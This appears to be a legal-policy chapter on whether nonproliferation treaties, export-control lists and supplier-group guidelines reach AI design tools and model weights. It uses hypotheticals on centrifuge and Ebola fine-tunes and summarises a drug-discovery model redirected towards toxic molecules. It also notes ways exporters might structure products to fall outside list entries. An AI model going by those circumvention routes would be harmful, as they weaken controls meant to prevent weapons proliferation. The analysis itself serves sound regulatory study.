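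The paragraph contains neither "technology" nor "software", and Article IV makes it difficult to read "equipment" as including a program. That article gives parties the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The drafters evidently had a phrase for knowledge and used it when promising access, but left it out when restricting supply.

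The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared" either. Fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to agree on a meaning, under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The group, now called the Zangger Committee, has 39 members. Exporting an item on its "trigger list" triggers the requirement for safeguards. According to a working paper by the committee (Zangger Committee, 2026), the list covers nuclear material, and plants and equipment for reactors, reprocessing, fuel fabrication, enrichment, heavy water production and uranium conversion. The members revise the list in fine detail. For example, they added text on valves for centrifuge plants in 2008, and clarified in November 2025 that controls on deuterium and heavy water apply only to exports for use in reactors.

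The 1985 review of the NPT encouraged the suppliers to take advances in technology into account when improving the list. That helps more with a new type of centrifuge than with an AI model, because the Committee's task is to interpret Article III.2, which covers equipment and material. If the members listed software, they would be adopting a common policy, not carrying out a treaty duty. The Committee's understandings have "no status in international law", according to its own history, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

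Article IV also protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a government that cannot get an engineering model for its fuel plant may complain that the supplier is withholding technological information. The supplier can answer that Article IV ties the right to conformity with Articles I and II, and that "fullest possible" leaves room for judgement. The treaty does not entitle any party to a particular file. In Resolution 1887 (2009), also reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Security Council recalled the Article IV right and, in the next paragraph, called for stricter national controls on exporting sensitive goods and technologies of the nuclear fuel cycle. The resolution thus includes the technologies that Article III.2 omits, but it only requests that states control them.

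### Countries outside the treaty, and inspectors who count uranium

India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, but Article III.2 still covers exports to them because it applies to exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. The Zangger Committee regards this as the paragraph's main significance, since such countries may have accepted no other non-proliferation obligation. The treaty does not bind the three countries as exporters, so a Pakistani or Indian company could export centrifuge parts or a centrifuge model without its government breaching the NPT. Resolution 1540 does bind their governments. Resolution 1887 called on them to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states and to follow its terms in the meantime, but none has joined.

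Safeguards pose a more basic difficulty. Article III.1 requires non-nuclear-weapon parties to accept them on all source and special fissionable material in their peaceful nuclear activities. Inspectors who check quantities of uranium would not notice if a team trained a model on enrichment engineering and sent it abroad.

The usual remedy for activities that involve no nuclear material is the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a state can make with the IAEA. It requires the state to declare fuel-cycle research that the government funds or controls, even when it uses no nuclear material. A state-funded project to build a model for designing centrifuges might well have to be declared. But the protocol is voluntary, and Resolution 1887 only calls on states to sign it. The IAEA would also learn only that the project existed, and the declaration would not stop anyone from copying the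 model's weights.

There is a good case for the treaty's emphasis on material, because a country with an excellent AI model still needs uranium, a plant to enrich it and probably years of work, and safeguards give inspectors a chance to notice. Missing controls on software probably matter less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, since nobody can order highly enriched uranium by post the way a biologist can order DNA.

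### What the Nuclear Suppliers Group adds

Suppliers addressed the omission of technology through a second group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they founded in 1975 after India's nuclear test. The Zangger list covers transfers of material and equipment, while the group's own two lists also cover technology (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The IAEA publishes both of the group's lists, with guidelines for applying them, as INFCIRC/254. Part 1 is a trigger list of nuclear items such as reactors and centrifuges. Part 2 covers dual-use items such as machine tools precise enough to make centrifuge parts. The current editions date from 21 April 2026.

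Under the guidelines, technology includes design information and can take the form of technical data, such as drawings, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Governments are to scrutinize technology directly associated with a listed item as closely as the item itself, as far as national law permits. The controls exclude public-domain information and basic scientific research.

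The software entries in Part 2 are narrow and apply only to particular machines. One covers software that raises the performance of frequency changers, which power centrifuge motors, to the level at which the hardware itself needs a licence. National law can be broader. The European Union's control list includes software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of the nuclear items on it, which would cover a program written to design centrifuge rotors.

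Neither part of INFCIRC/254 lists simulation code as a separate category. Being useful to a centrifuge designer does not by itself put an ordinary engineering program, such as one that calculates stresses or gas flow, on the lists. The United States goes further, with its own national entry for software that models neutron behaviour, the movement of radiation, or the flow of materials under pressure. Reactor engineers, physicists and weapon designers all use such programs, which makes it harder for 48 governments to agree on controls.

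The Nuclear Suppliers Group's catch-all control, in Part 2 of its guidelines, could apply to a general simulation program or language model if the exporter knew that the customer wanted it for a nuclear explosive. The group also offers its members a document of good practices on intangible transfers, but this is only advice, and each government decides how to license an email or a download.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions of supply are also stricter than the Zangger Committee's. Zangger members can export to a state outside the NPT if safeguards cover the item and the material connected with it. Part 1 of INFCIRC/254, the group's guidelines, normally requires the recipient state to have safeguards on all its nuclear material. This partly closes the gap for countries outside the treaty, though the group made an exception for India in 2008.

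### A model trained on centrifuge manuals

Suppose an engineering company fine-tunes an open-weight language model by training it further on the company's unpublished manuals, drawings and test reports for gas centrifuges. The resulting model can suggest design changes and diagnose faults. A fuel company abroad asks for a copy of the weights. Its country is a non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT and has a declared enrichment plant.

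Articles I and II do not prohibit the transfer of the model, because the customer makes reactor fuel. However, if the exporter is in a nuclear-weapon state whose government approves the transfer knowing that the fuel plant is a cover for a bomb programme, that government breaches Article I. Otherwise, only Article III.2 could apply, and it does not, because the model is neither nuclear material nor specially designed equipment.

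If the customer ordered one specially designed valve, the exporter's government would have to make sure that the uranium in the plant was under safeguards. But the treaty would allow the same government to let the company email the model without any conditions, even to a customer in a country with no inspectors.

The answer is different under Part 1 of the supplier guidelines. Gas centrifuges are on its trigger list, so the company's manuals and drawings are controlled technology, and it needs a licence to send them. If a user can ask the model for the dimensions of a component and get the figures in the drawing, a licensing officer can reasonably treat the weights as technical data in an unusual format, even though they do not contain the manuals as readable pages. The company might object that nobody can point to where the figures are in the weights, but that is also true of many compressed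 or encrypted files, at least until someone opens them. The officer's case is much weaker if tests show that the model has only become better at general mechanical engineering.

An officer in the European Union could also try to apply the software entry. "Modified" describes fine-tuning well, since the company altered a general model for centrifuge work. The company might dispute that the entry covers the weights, because the control lists define a program as a sequence of instructions and weights by themselves are a set of numbers. Its argument would be weaker if it sent the code that runs the model along with the weights.

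Even a friendly government might refuse the licence. Under Part 1's special provisions for enrichment, suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring technology that would let a customer design and manufacture its own enrichment equipment. This is meant to let the customer operate a plant without learning how to copy it, and an AI model that explained the design would defeat that purpose.

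Other facts would change the analysis:

- The customer uses the model through an API, and the weights stay at home. An answer that contains controlled details is still a transfer of technology, and the service resembles consulting, which is technical assistance. The company would have to think about licensing the service and not only the file.
- The company trained the model only on published papers and patents. Those are in the public domain, and the guidelines have no rule for a model that is more useful than the papers it learned from. If it worked out unpublished design details from them, the details would not be public, although no engineer had ever written them down.
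- The customer wants the original open-weight model, without the extra training. No entry covers it, and anyone can download it already. Only the catch-all control is left, and it gives the exporting government little to enforce.

So the treaty does not restrict this transfer, but the supplier guidelines probably do. Because of Resolution 1540, that also matters for countries outside the group.

### The 2026 Review Conference

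NPT parties normally hold a conference every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh took place in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, decided not to put the final draft forward. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that he said "a very important reason" was a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping the line and Iran refused to accept it.

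The delegates did discuss AI, mainly as a danger in the control of existing weapons. Viet's first draft, of 6 May, called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Several states complained that it did not adequately address AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). A later version kept the language on human control and sought to reduce risks from AI. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) compares the drafts and finds that on 21 May Viet replaced all this with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". That phrase was still in the last draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

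None of the wording on AI that these accounts describe addresses whether a model could help a private group or a country without nuclear weapons to obtain one. A delegation may have raised this in the committee on safeguards and export controls, but it had no visible effect on the drafts.

Earlier meetings were similar. Before the conference, Schiff and Ashtakala observed in *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* (2026) that NPT debates about new technology had focused overwhelmingly on military uses. At the 2025 preparatory meeting, for example, Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command systems could lead to "catastrophic escalation", and Brazil said it raised the chance of nuclear use. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (2025), Alvira called the discussions of AI at recent meetings "vague and overarching".

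Both pieces recommend paying more attention to how AI can help safeguards. The IAEA already uses machine learning to analyse public information and large datasets, and Schiff and Ashtakala wanted the conference to hold a technical dialogue on AI in verification. That would bring AI into the non-proliferation part of the debate as a tool for inspectors, not as something that might need an export licence. Diplomats had at least one opportunity to consider the subject more broadly. In February the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held an online briefing, *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), on AI and all three of the treaty's concerns: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use.

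An agreed document could have encouraged governments to apply their technology controls to AI models. The 2010 Review Conference set a precedent by encouraging parties to use multilaterally agreed guidelines when they wrote their own export controls. But the document could not have added "software" to Article III.2. That would take an amendment, and Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The same states would then have to ratify the amendment, and it would bind only the countries that did. A separate AI treaty modelled on the NPT, as some have proposed, would leave Article III.2 unchanged. The parties next hold a preparatory meeting in 2028 and a Review Conference in 2031.

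## Do the biological and chemical weapons conventions reach design tools?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) both ban a toxin made as a weapon, even if it is new, was designed by an AI model and is on no list. Neither bans the model itself, but a government can break the conventions by helping others make weapons, with a model or by other means. The CWC forbids its parties to help anyone do this, while the BWC's express ban covers only help to states and international organisations.

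### Weapons defined by their purpose

Both conventions use a general-purpose criterion, which means they ban substances by purpose rather than by a closed list. Under Article I of the BWC, as quoted by UNODA, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease.) The same substance can therefore be lawful for one use and unlawful for another. A clinic may keep tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, to treat muscle spasms. A defence ministry would struggle to justify storing kilograms of it for peaceful purposes.

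Article II of the CWC defines chemical weapons in much the same way. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons are permitted. So are domestic riot control and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student conferences, explains.

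If someone uses a design tool to invent a protein that stops the heart, and then makes it to poison people, Article I of the BWC applies. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it does not matter that a model generated the sequence. Article I also covers new pathogens, because the BWC's Seventh Review Conference declared in 2011 that it applies to artificially created or altered agents and their components.

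The CWC's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, but they do not limit the ban. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, and it was still a chemical weapon under the convention. The parties added four entries for nerve agents in 2020.

Both bans cover development as well as production, so they apply before anyone has made anything. A military laboratory that uses a design tool to invent a toxin for an attack has probably started to develop a weapon, even if it has only a sequence on a screen. But Article I of the BWC does not mention research, so a government could claim that it was only studying what was possible. That claim would become less believable with each step towards production.

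### Are model weights "equipment"?

Article I of the BWC also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile purposes. If a design tool's weights counted as such equipment, no party to the convention could keep them.

The phrase "designed to use" excludes nearly every design tool. The detergent chemist's model designs proteins, and its developers built it for peaceful work. Even a model that a military laboratory trained to make viruses more contagious would help create an agent rather than use one. The laboratory would still break Article I by developing such a virus, whether or not the model counted as equipment. Software that controls a sprayer built to spread a pathogen comes closer to fitting the wording, because it is part of a machine that uses the agent.

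The word "equipment" also fits a file of numbers poorly. Article X, on peaceful cooperation, lists "scientific and technological information" separately from equipment, which counts against reading "equipment" to include software. The same distinction in the NPT counts against reading the word that way there. A lawyer could answer that "equipment" has come to include software since 1972, and that the 2011 conference applied Article I to all relevant scientific and technological developments. Even then, the lawyer would have to show that somebody designed the file to use a biological agent.

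The broader reading would also make Article II awkward to apply. That article gave parties nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy banned items or divert them to peaceful purposes. A government cannot destroy model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, as it could a stock of anthrax.

The CWC's definition of equipment is even narrower, covering equipment intended for use directly in connection with the employment of chemical munitions and devices. Kiribati's act on the convention, published by PacLII, a database of Pacific island law, follows that definition. A molecule generator is used to design chemicals, long before any munition or device is employed.

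### Helping a state and helping a private group

Article III of the 1972 BWC bars parties from transferring the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". It also bars them from "in any way" assisting, encouraging or inducing "any State, group of States or international organisations" to manufacture or otherwise acquire those items. The phrase "group of States" does not include armed groups.

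The corresponding clause of the CWC, Article I(1)(d), is simpler. In the text on PacLII, parties undertake never to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do anything the convention prohibits a party from doing.

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Items a party may not transfer | Banned agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery | Chemical weapons |
| To whom | Any recipient | Anyone |
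| Whom a party may not assist | States, groups of states, international organisations | Anyone |
| In doing what | Manufacturing or otherwise acquiring the banned items | Any activity prohibited to a party, including development and use |

For design tools, the assistance clauses matter more than the transfer clauses, because giving someone a model does not transfer an agent or a weapon. A ministry that knowingly gives a model to another government's biological weapons programme breaches Article III, but the assistance clause does not expressly cover giving it to an armed group.

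As the last row of the table shows, the BWC clause covers help to "manufacture or otherwise acquire", but not help to develop, which is the stage at which people use a design tool. This omission matters less if a state goes on to manufacture the agent, because someone who helped to design it has then helped with the manufacture "in any way". It could matter if the recipients never get past the design stage.

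The BWC's review conferences have partly dealt with private recipients. The 2011 conference reaffirmed that Article III is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient at the international, national or sub-national level, and called for effective national export controls. UNODA's support unit for the convention collected earlier understandings of this kind in a 2016 background document. Such understandings are politically binding, and lawyers may also use an agreement among the parties to interpret a treaty. However, the word "recipient" comes from the article's transfer clause. The statement therefore confirms that no party may give anthrax to a terrorist cell, but it doesn't settle whether a party may help the cell with software. Reading the entire article as covering private groups fits the convention's purpose, but the text would support a government that disputed that reading.

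The CWC fills much of this gap for toxins. Toxins are toxic chemicals produced by living things, so both conventions cover them. Ricin, for example, is on the CWC's strictest schedule. A ministry that knowingly helped an armed group design a protein toxin would therefore breach Article I(1)(d) of the CWC, regardless of Article III of the BWC. The gap remains for pathogens because viruses and bacteria are not toxic chemicals. Resolution 1540's ban on supporting non-State actors covers both toxins and pathogens.

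The ban on helping "anyone" with an activity "prohibited to a State Party" is better read as covering help to private groups, even though they are not parties, because "anyone" would otherwise add little. *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority for the convention (NACWC), likewise says that parties may not aid banned activity by individuals, groups or other states. The clause does not specify how much the helper must know, so publishing weights for the whole world raises the same doubts as under Resolution 1540.

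### What national law must forbid

Neither convention binds companies directly. Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of the banned items on its territory. It does not mention assistance. A government could cite the duty to "prevent" to justify a rule that users of dangerous design tools be screened. But it would be hard to show that a government without such a rule was in breach, because each party judges for itself what is necessary.

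Article VII of the CWC is more specific. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids a party to do, including by passing criminal laws. Those laws must also apply to its citizens abroad. The convention prohibits assisting "anyone", so every party should have made such assistance a crime.

For example, Pakistan's ordinance on the CWC, which the human-rights website Derechos reproduces, begins "No person shall" and then repeats the convention's list almost word for word, including the ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing "any other person" in any way. This wording would cover an engineer in Lahore who knowingly helped a would-be poisoner run a molecule generator, even if the engineer never touched a chemical and no control list mentioned the software. India reached a similar result by putting the convention's own text into a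 statute. NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* places Article I, including the word "anyone", in the statute's schedule.

These laws punish a person who helps a wrongdoer, but they do not require the engineer to check customers before opening accounts for them or to get a licence before emailing the model to another country.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

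*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes an experiment in which they took a commercial model that generates molecules for medicine and redirected it towards toxic ones. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the OPCW, the organisation that implements the CWC, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical warfare agents.

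The experiment shows that a tool built for medicine can quickly produce candidates for chemical weapons. It does not show that the candidates would work, because the toxicity scores were predictions and the researchers made none of the molecules. Somebody who wanted a weapon would still have to find a way to make one, obtain the ingredients and avoid being killed in the process.

The researchers do not appear to have broken the CWC, because they had only descriptions of toxic chemicals and wanted to warn people about misuse. Making a trace of one molecule to test a detector would also have been allowed, since protection against toxic chemicals is a permitted purpose. A government laboratory could use the same software and produce the same list of molecules, but if it ran the search to choose a new nerve agent for its army, it would be developing a chemical weapon. It would probably also be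 engaging in "military preparations" to use one, which Article I bans separately.

The experiment poses a bigger problem for the inspectors. The advisers note that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls. Any of them would be a chemical weapon if held by someone who intended to use it as a poison. But governments declare chemical activities mainly by schedule and quantity. A plant that makes an ordinary unscheduled organic chemical must be declared only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, and a small laboratory with a few grams of a new poison has nothing to declare. Nor does someone running a computer search, which involves no chemicals.

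The same problem affects ingredients. AI tools that plan chemical syntheses might find routes to a known agent from unscheduled precursors, and the advisers call such routes potential "blind spots" in verification. They recommend that OPCW staff explore using AI to map the chemicals around known agents and look for these routes. This work would be close to what Urbina and colleagues did, and the general-purpose criterion allows it because its purpose is protective.

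### What the chemical convention's advisers want

The OPCW's Director-General had already described AI as fundamentally reshaping synthetic biology and organic chemistry in a response to the organisation's scientific advisers (OPCW, 2025). By then, a temporary group of 15 experts from 14 countries was studying the subject. The group met in The Hague and Shanghai during 2025, heard 26 presentations and delivered its report in March 2026.

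On misuse, the group wrote that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance", but thought it could help fill gaps, for example by contributing to certification standards for AI in chemistry. Several of the group's 16 recommendations concern design tools. It recommended that OPCW staff keep a list of companies and open-source projects that offer synthesis-planning software, with special attention to tools that don't require an identity check. It also recommended that staff work with national experts to identify warning signs of misuse, such as unusual query patterns or sensitive queries sent over anonymous connections.

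None of this would require a developer to do anything. The group discussed user checks, filters that block requests for banned chemicals, and tests of models before release, but only as measures vendors could adopt. A large share of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI to process declarations, identify chemicals and train inspectors.

The group also considered cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments at the provider's site. It cited a study by RAND, an American research organisation, that identified 15 providers. A customer could design a molecule with an AI model and have it made without handling any ingredients, so monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment would not identify everyone who has chemicals made. The convention applies more easily to this arrangement than to a model alone, because the provider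 physically makes the chemical at a site subject to the laws of the country it is in.

The European Union (2026) welcomed the report and asked for a process open to all parties, outside experts and civil society. India (2026) took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations on how they would work in practice, what they would cost and how they would affect the OPCW's staff. It also stressed Article XI of the CWC, under which parties promote trade in chemicals and the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. It presented the Trusted AI Commons as a useful approach. This is a voluntary collection of AI resources that several countries had endorsed at a summit in India the month before. India mainly wanted wider access to AI, which could conflict with any future attempt to restrict design tools.

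### The American proposal for AI verification

The BWC has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, so President Donald Trump surprised diplomats on 23 September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's parties to focus less on analysing the details and more on using the unexpected political opening. Few details were available, because the White House released no plan and the United States submitted no working paper to the BWC meetings in December, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a critical account on The Trench, a blog on biological and chemical disarmament.

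It held a lunchtime side event on 15 December instead. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his final paragraph. The annual Meeting of States Parties opened that day and closed the same day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

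Some of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, and better DNA screening would make it harder to turn a model's output into an organism. But the proposal would use AI to check whether states comply and would not restrict the design tools themselves. The general-purpose criterion would also limit what the AI could detect. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may run the same model on the same virus, so a system analysing their data would still have to infer each laboratory's intent.

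### The Working Group and the dispute over transfers

The main negotiations on the BWC take place in a Working Group that the 2022 Review Conference set up to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes science and technology, compliance and verification, and it works by consensus. Delegates had formally agreed on about half of its draft report when the December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events (2025). *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that they had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of the August 2026 session, either formally or in informal talks. That figure overstates their progress, because governments may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails.

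On the first morning in August, the Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and the collective ability to prevent their misuse. The draft would create a science and technology mechanism with a Review Group that reports to the parties every year. This would give the parties a regular occasion to discuss design tools, something they now lack, but the mechanism would only advise, not regulate.

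It also proposes another working group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", less than a year after the president had promised to enforce the convention.

The hardest dispute is over exports. Article X of the BWC gives parties the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and Article III forbids them to transfer weapons to anyone. Countries that import biotechnology want to be able to challenge a refused licence, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. The 2011 Review Conference repeated that parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers of knowledge and technology for legitimate purposes.

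This argument would also apply to export licences for model weights. An exporting government could say that it was carrying out Article III, while a university abroad that wanted the model for vaccine research could ask its own government to object under Article X. Neither article sets out which claim takes priority. In August the delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions only after rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, and one of its sub-paragraphs has still not been agreed.

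The Working Group is due to hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026 and report to a Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

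## Which biological software do the export-control lists name?

The weapons conventions leave licensing to national law, so an exporter who wants to know whether a design tool needs a licence has to check a control list. For biology, Australia Group members copy their entries from the group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025). The list, dated 1 October 2025, names one kind of software: programs that are made for certain DNA-making machines and can turn sequence data into working genetic elements. It has no entry for AI models of any kind, including protein and genome models. Its controls on technology might cover a few private models, but they exempt anything already public, which includes most open-weight models.

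### How an entry works

Most entries start with a piece of equipment. Item 2 on the Australia Group's list, for example, is a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) that holds at least 20 litres and lets no aerosols escape. A control list may then add the software and technology that go with the equipment. American and European lists share a numbering system in which a letter shows the type of item. 2B352 is biological equipment, 2D352 is software for some of that equipment, and 2E001 is technology. The 2 stands for "materials processing", which also includes machine tools.

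Export-control lists can cover software in two ways, according to a guide to export controls on AI by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A list can name a program and describe it technically, or it can cover all software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. The EU's nuclear entries take the second, broader approach. The Australia Group's biological list takes the first, since its software controls "only apply where specifically indicated". A program written to run a listed fermenter or freeze-dryer needs no licence under the list because the entries for that equipment don't mention software.

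Nearly any engineering knowledge helps to make something on a list, so most lists control technology only if it is "required". The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines "required" technology in its military section as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". Dual-use lists use much the same words. Drawings of the seals that keep aerosols inside a 20-litre fermenter would meet this definition, but a general guide to welding stainless steel would not, even though welding is necessary to build the tank.

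The Australia Group's text covers technology "directly associated with" listed pathogens, toxins or equipment, as far as national law permits. This is looser than the "required" test, because a report can be directly associated with a virus without being responsible for anything the virus does. A country that applies the "required" test may therefore control less than the group's text would allow.

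### The software in item 10

Item 10 covers nucleic acid synthesisers, which make DNA or RNA, and machines that also assemble the pieces. It applies only to machines that are at least partly automated and designed to make unbroken strands of more than 500 letters. Three letters code for one amino acid, so 500 letters are enough for a protein of about 166 amino acids.

The Australia Group also lists software that is designed for these machines and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". A program must meet both conditions to be covered. A functional genetic element is, roughly, a stretch of DNA that does something in a cell, such as a gene together with the switch that turns it on.

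No other entry mentions software. Item 11 covers peptide synthesisers, which join amino acids into short chains without using DNA, but not the software that runs them. The group also keeps an appendix of unlisted goods that governments should warn industry about, which includes small fermenters and crop-spraying drones but no software. On the chemical side, the American rules name software for toxic gas monitors, which is used to detect poisons rather than design them.

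### How governments agreed on the entry

The software entry began in the United States. A 2018 law requires the government to identify emerging technologies that need export controls, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security identified this software as one. The Bureau published a draft rule on 6 November 2020. It explained with the final rule in the Federal Register (2021) that the software could run listed machines to generate pathogens and toxins without the user having to acquire controlled organisms or genetic elements.

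The draft drew comments from four respondents. One argued that the 2018 law applied to "technology" and so not to software, and the Bureau answered that the word had a wider meaning in that law. Another objection was to the phrase "capable of", because an exporter might not know that a product could do something it was never designed for. The Bureau replied that a control limited to software designed for generating pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". Manufacturers can build a check for dangerous sequences into benchtop synthesisers, and a more sympathetic respondent worried that someone who easily obtained the operating software might learn to get round it.

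The law also requires the State Department to propose such controls to the supplier groups. Members of the Australia Group discussed the software at a virtual meeting in May 2021. They adopted the entry by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a participant objects by a set date, and finalised the decision on 6 August, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands Controls on Exports of Software* (2021). The American rule took effect on 5 October, eleven months after the draft.

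The rule requires a licence for 2D352 software mainly when it goes to countries outside the Australia Group. It also covers the technology for developing that software and applies to deemed exports, so an American company may need a licence before it shows the source code to a foreign engineer in its own office. The Bureau assumed only 15 licence applications in its cost estimate.

This is the nearest precedent for listing a biological design tool. It shows that more than 40 governments can agree to control biological software and define it by what it does, without first listing dangerous sequences. The Bureau's reason also applies to design tools, which may likewise help someone who has no access to a controlled sample. But the members tied the software to a synthesiser they already controlled, so a licensing officer can start with that machine and ask which programs were written for it.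 A free-standing protein model isn't tied to a controlled machine, so writing an entry for it would be much harder.

### Software that drives a synthesiser

Suppose a company sells a benchtop machine that makes DNA strands of 2,000 letters, along with a program to run it. The customer types in a protein. The program works out a DNA sequence that codes for it, adds the regulatory sequences a cell needs to read the gene, and sends the design to the machine to be made.

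The machine is on the list because it is automated and exceeds the 500-letter threshold. The program meets both conditions because the company wrote it for this machine and it both designs and builds genetic elements. The company therefore needs a licence unless an exclusion applies. The group exempts software that shops sell from stock without restriction, provided that users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. A program that comes with a laboratory machine and a service contract probably doesn't qualify. A free, open-source program that does the same job on the same machine would be exempt as public-domain software.

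The company might try to split the program in two. A design package would run on the customer's laptop and produce a finished sequence for any brand of synthesiser, while a separate driver would accept the sequence and operate the pumps. Read literally, the list covers neither program, because neither can both design and build a sequence. But if the company sold them together, an officer could point to the definition of software as "a collection of one or more" programs and treat them as a single product. That argument is weaker when the design package comes from another firm.

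The entry could also cover an AI model if the manufacturer built one into the machine's software, for instance to suggest improved versions of the customer's protein. The whole package would then need a licence. If the manufacturer offered the model's weights separately, for use on any computer, it would be hard to argue that they were designed for a synthesiser.

### A general open-weight model

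The detergent chemist's design tool is a more typical case. In this hypothetical, its developers trained it on public databases of proteins from all kinds of organisms and put the weights online for anyone to download.

Item 10 does not cover it, because the developers did not design it for a synthesiser. Users may later send its output to one, but they could do the same with text from a text editor. A genome model comes a little closer to being covered because it writes DNA directly, but it was not designed for a synthesiser either.

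The weights would be hard to classify as technology "directly associated with" a listed pathogen. The training data may include proteins from listed viruses, so the model has probably learned something about them, but it has learned far more about everything else. Under the "required" test, an official would have to show that the weights are peculiarly responsible for some controlled characteristic, even though the model is about as useful for yeast. SIPRI similarly concludes that most basic machine-learning algorithms would fail the test because their applications are so broad. It adds that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

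Even if an official won these arguments, the public-domain exclusion would exempt the model, because anyone can already download it. But the list's lack of an entry for the model matters more. If the developers withdrew the weights and sold them instead, the exclusion would not cover those sales, though the developers would still need no licence unless the catch-all control applied.

### Private weights trained on a listed virus

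The answer is least certain for private weights trained on unpublished data about a dangerous organism. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) includes avian influenza, foot-and-mouth disease and all the Ebola viruses. Suppose a vaccine company has measured how thousands of mutations in Ebola's surface protein affect the virus's ability to enter human cells. It fine-tunes an open-weight protein model on these results and keeps the new weights secret. The model can now predict how well variants that nobody has made would enter cells. A research partner in a country outside the group then asks for a copy of the weights.

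Item 10 is again irrelevant, so the only possible basis for control is the section on technology. Whether that section applies depends on whether the weights are legally software or technology. The vaccine company would want them to be software, because the Australia Group controls software only where an entry names it. If they are technology, they may need a licence. The company that fine-tuned a model on centrifuge manuals had the opposite interest, since it gained by denying that its weights were software.

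Model weights fit the definition of technology better than that of software. As in the centrifuge case, bare weights are hard to call a "sequence of instructions", but technical data can include "models, formulae, tables". The drafters presumably meant engineering models, though the word fits trained models well enough. According to SIPRI, technical data could "conceivably" include trained models, and a state may treat a model as either software or technology.

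The company could reasonably reply that weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and that some file formats store the steps of the calculation with the numbers, so those files do contain instructions. The military section of the UK government's list also blurs the line between technology and software, because it includes algorithms and source code, which most people would call software, among the forms technology can take. A bare file of weights still seems to fit better under technology. For a package of weights and code, an official could apply the technology rules to the weights and the software rules to the code.

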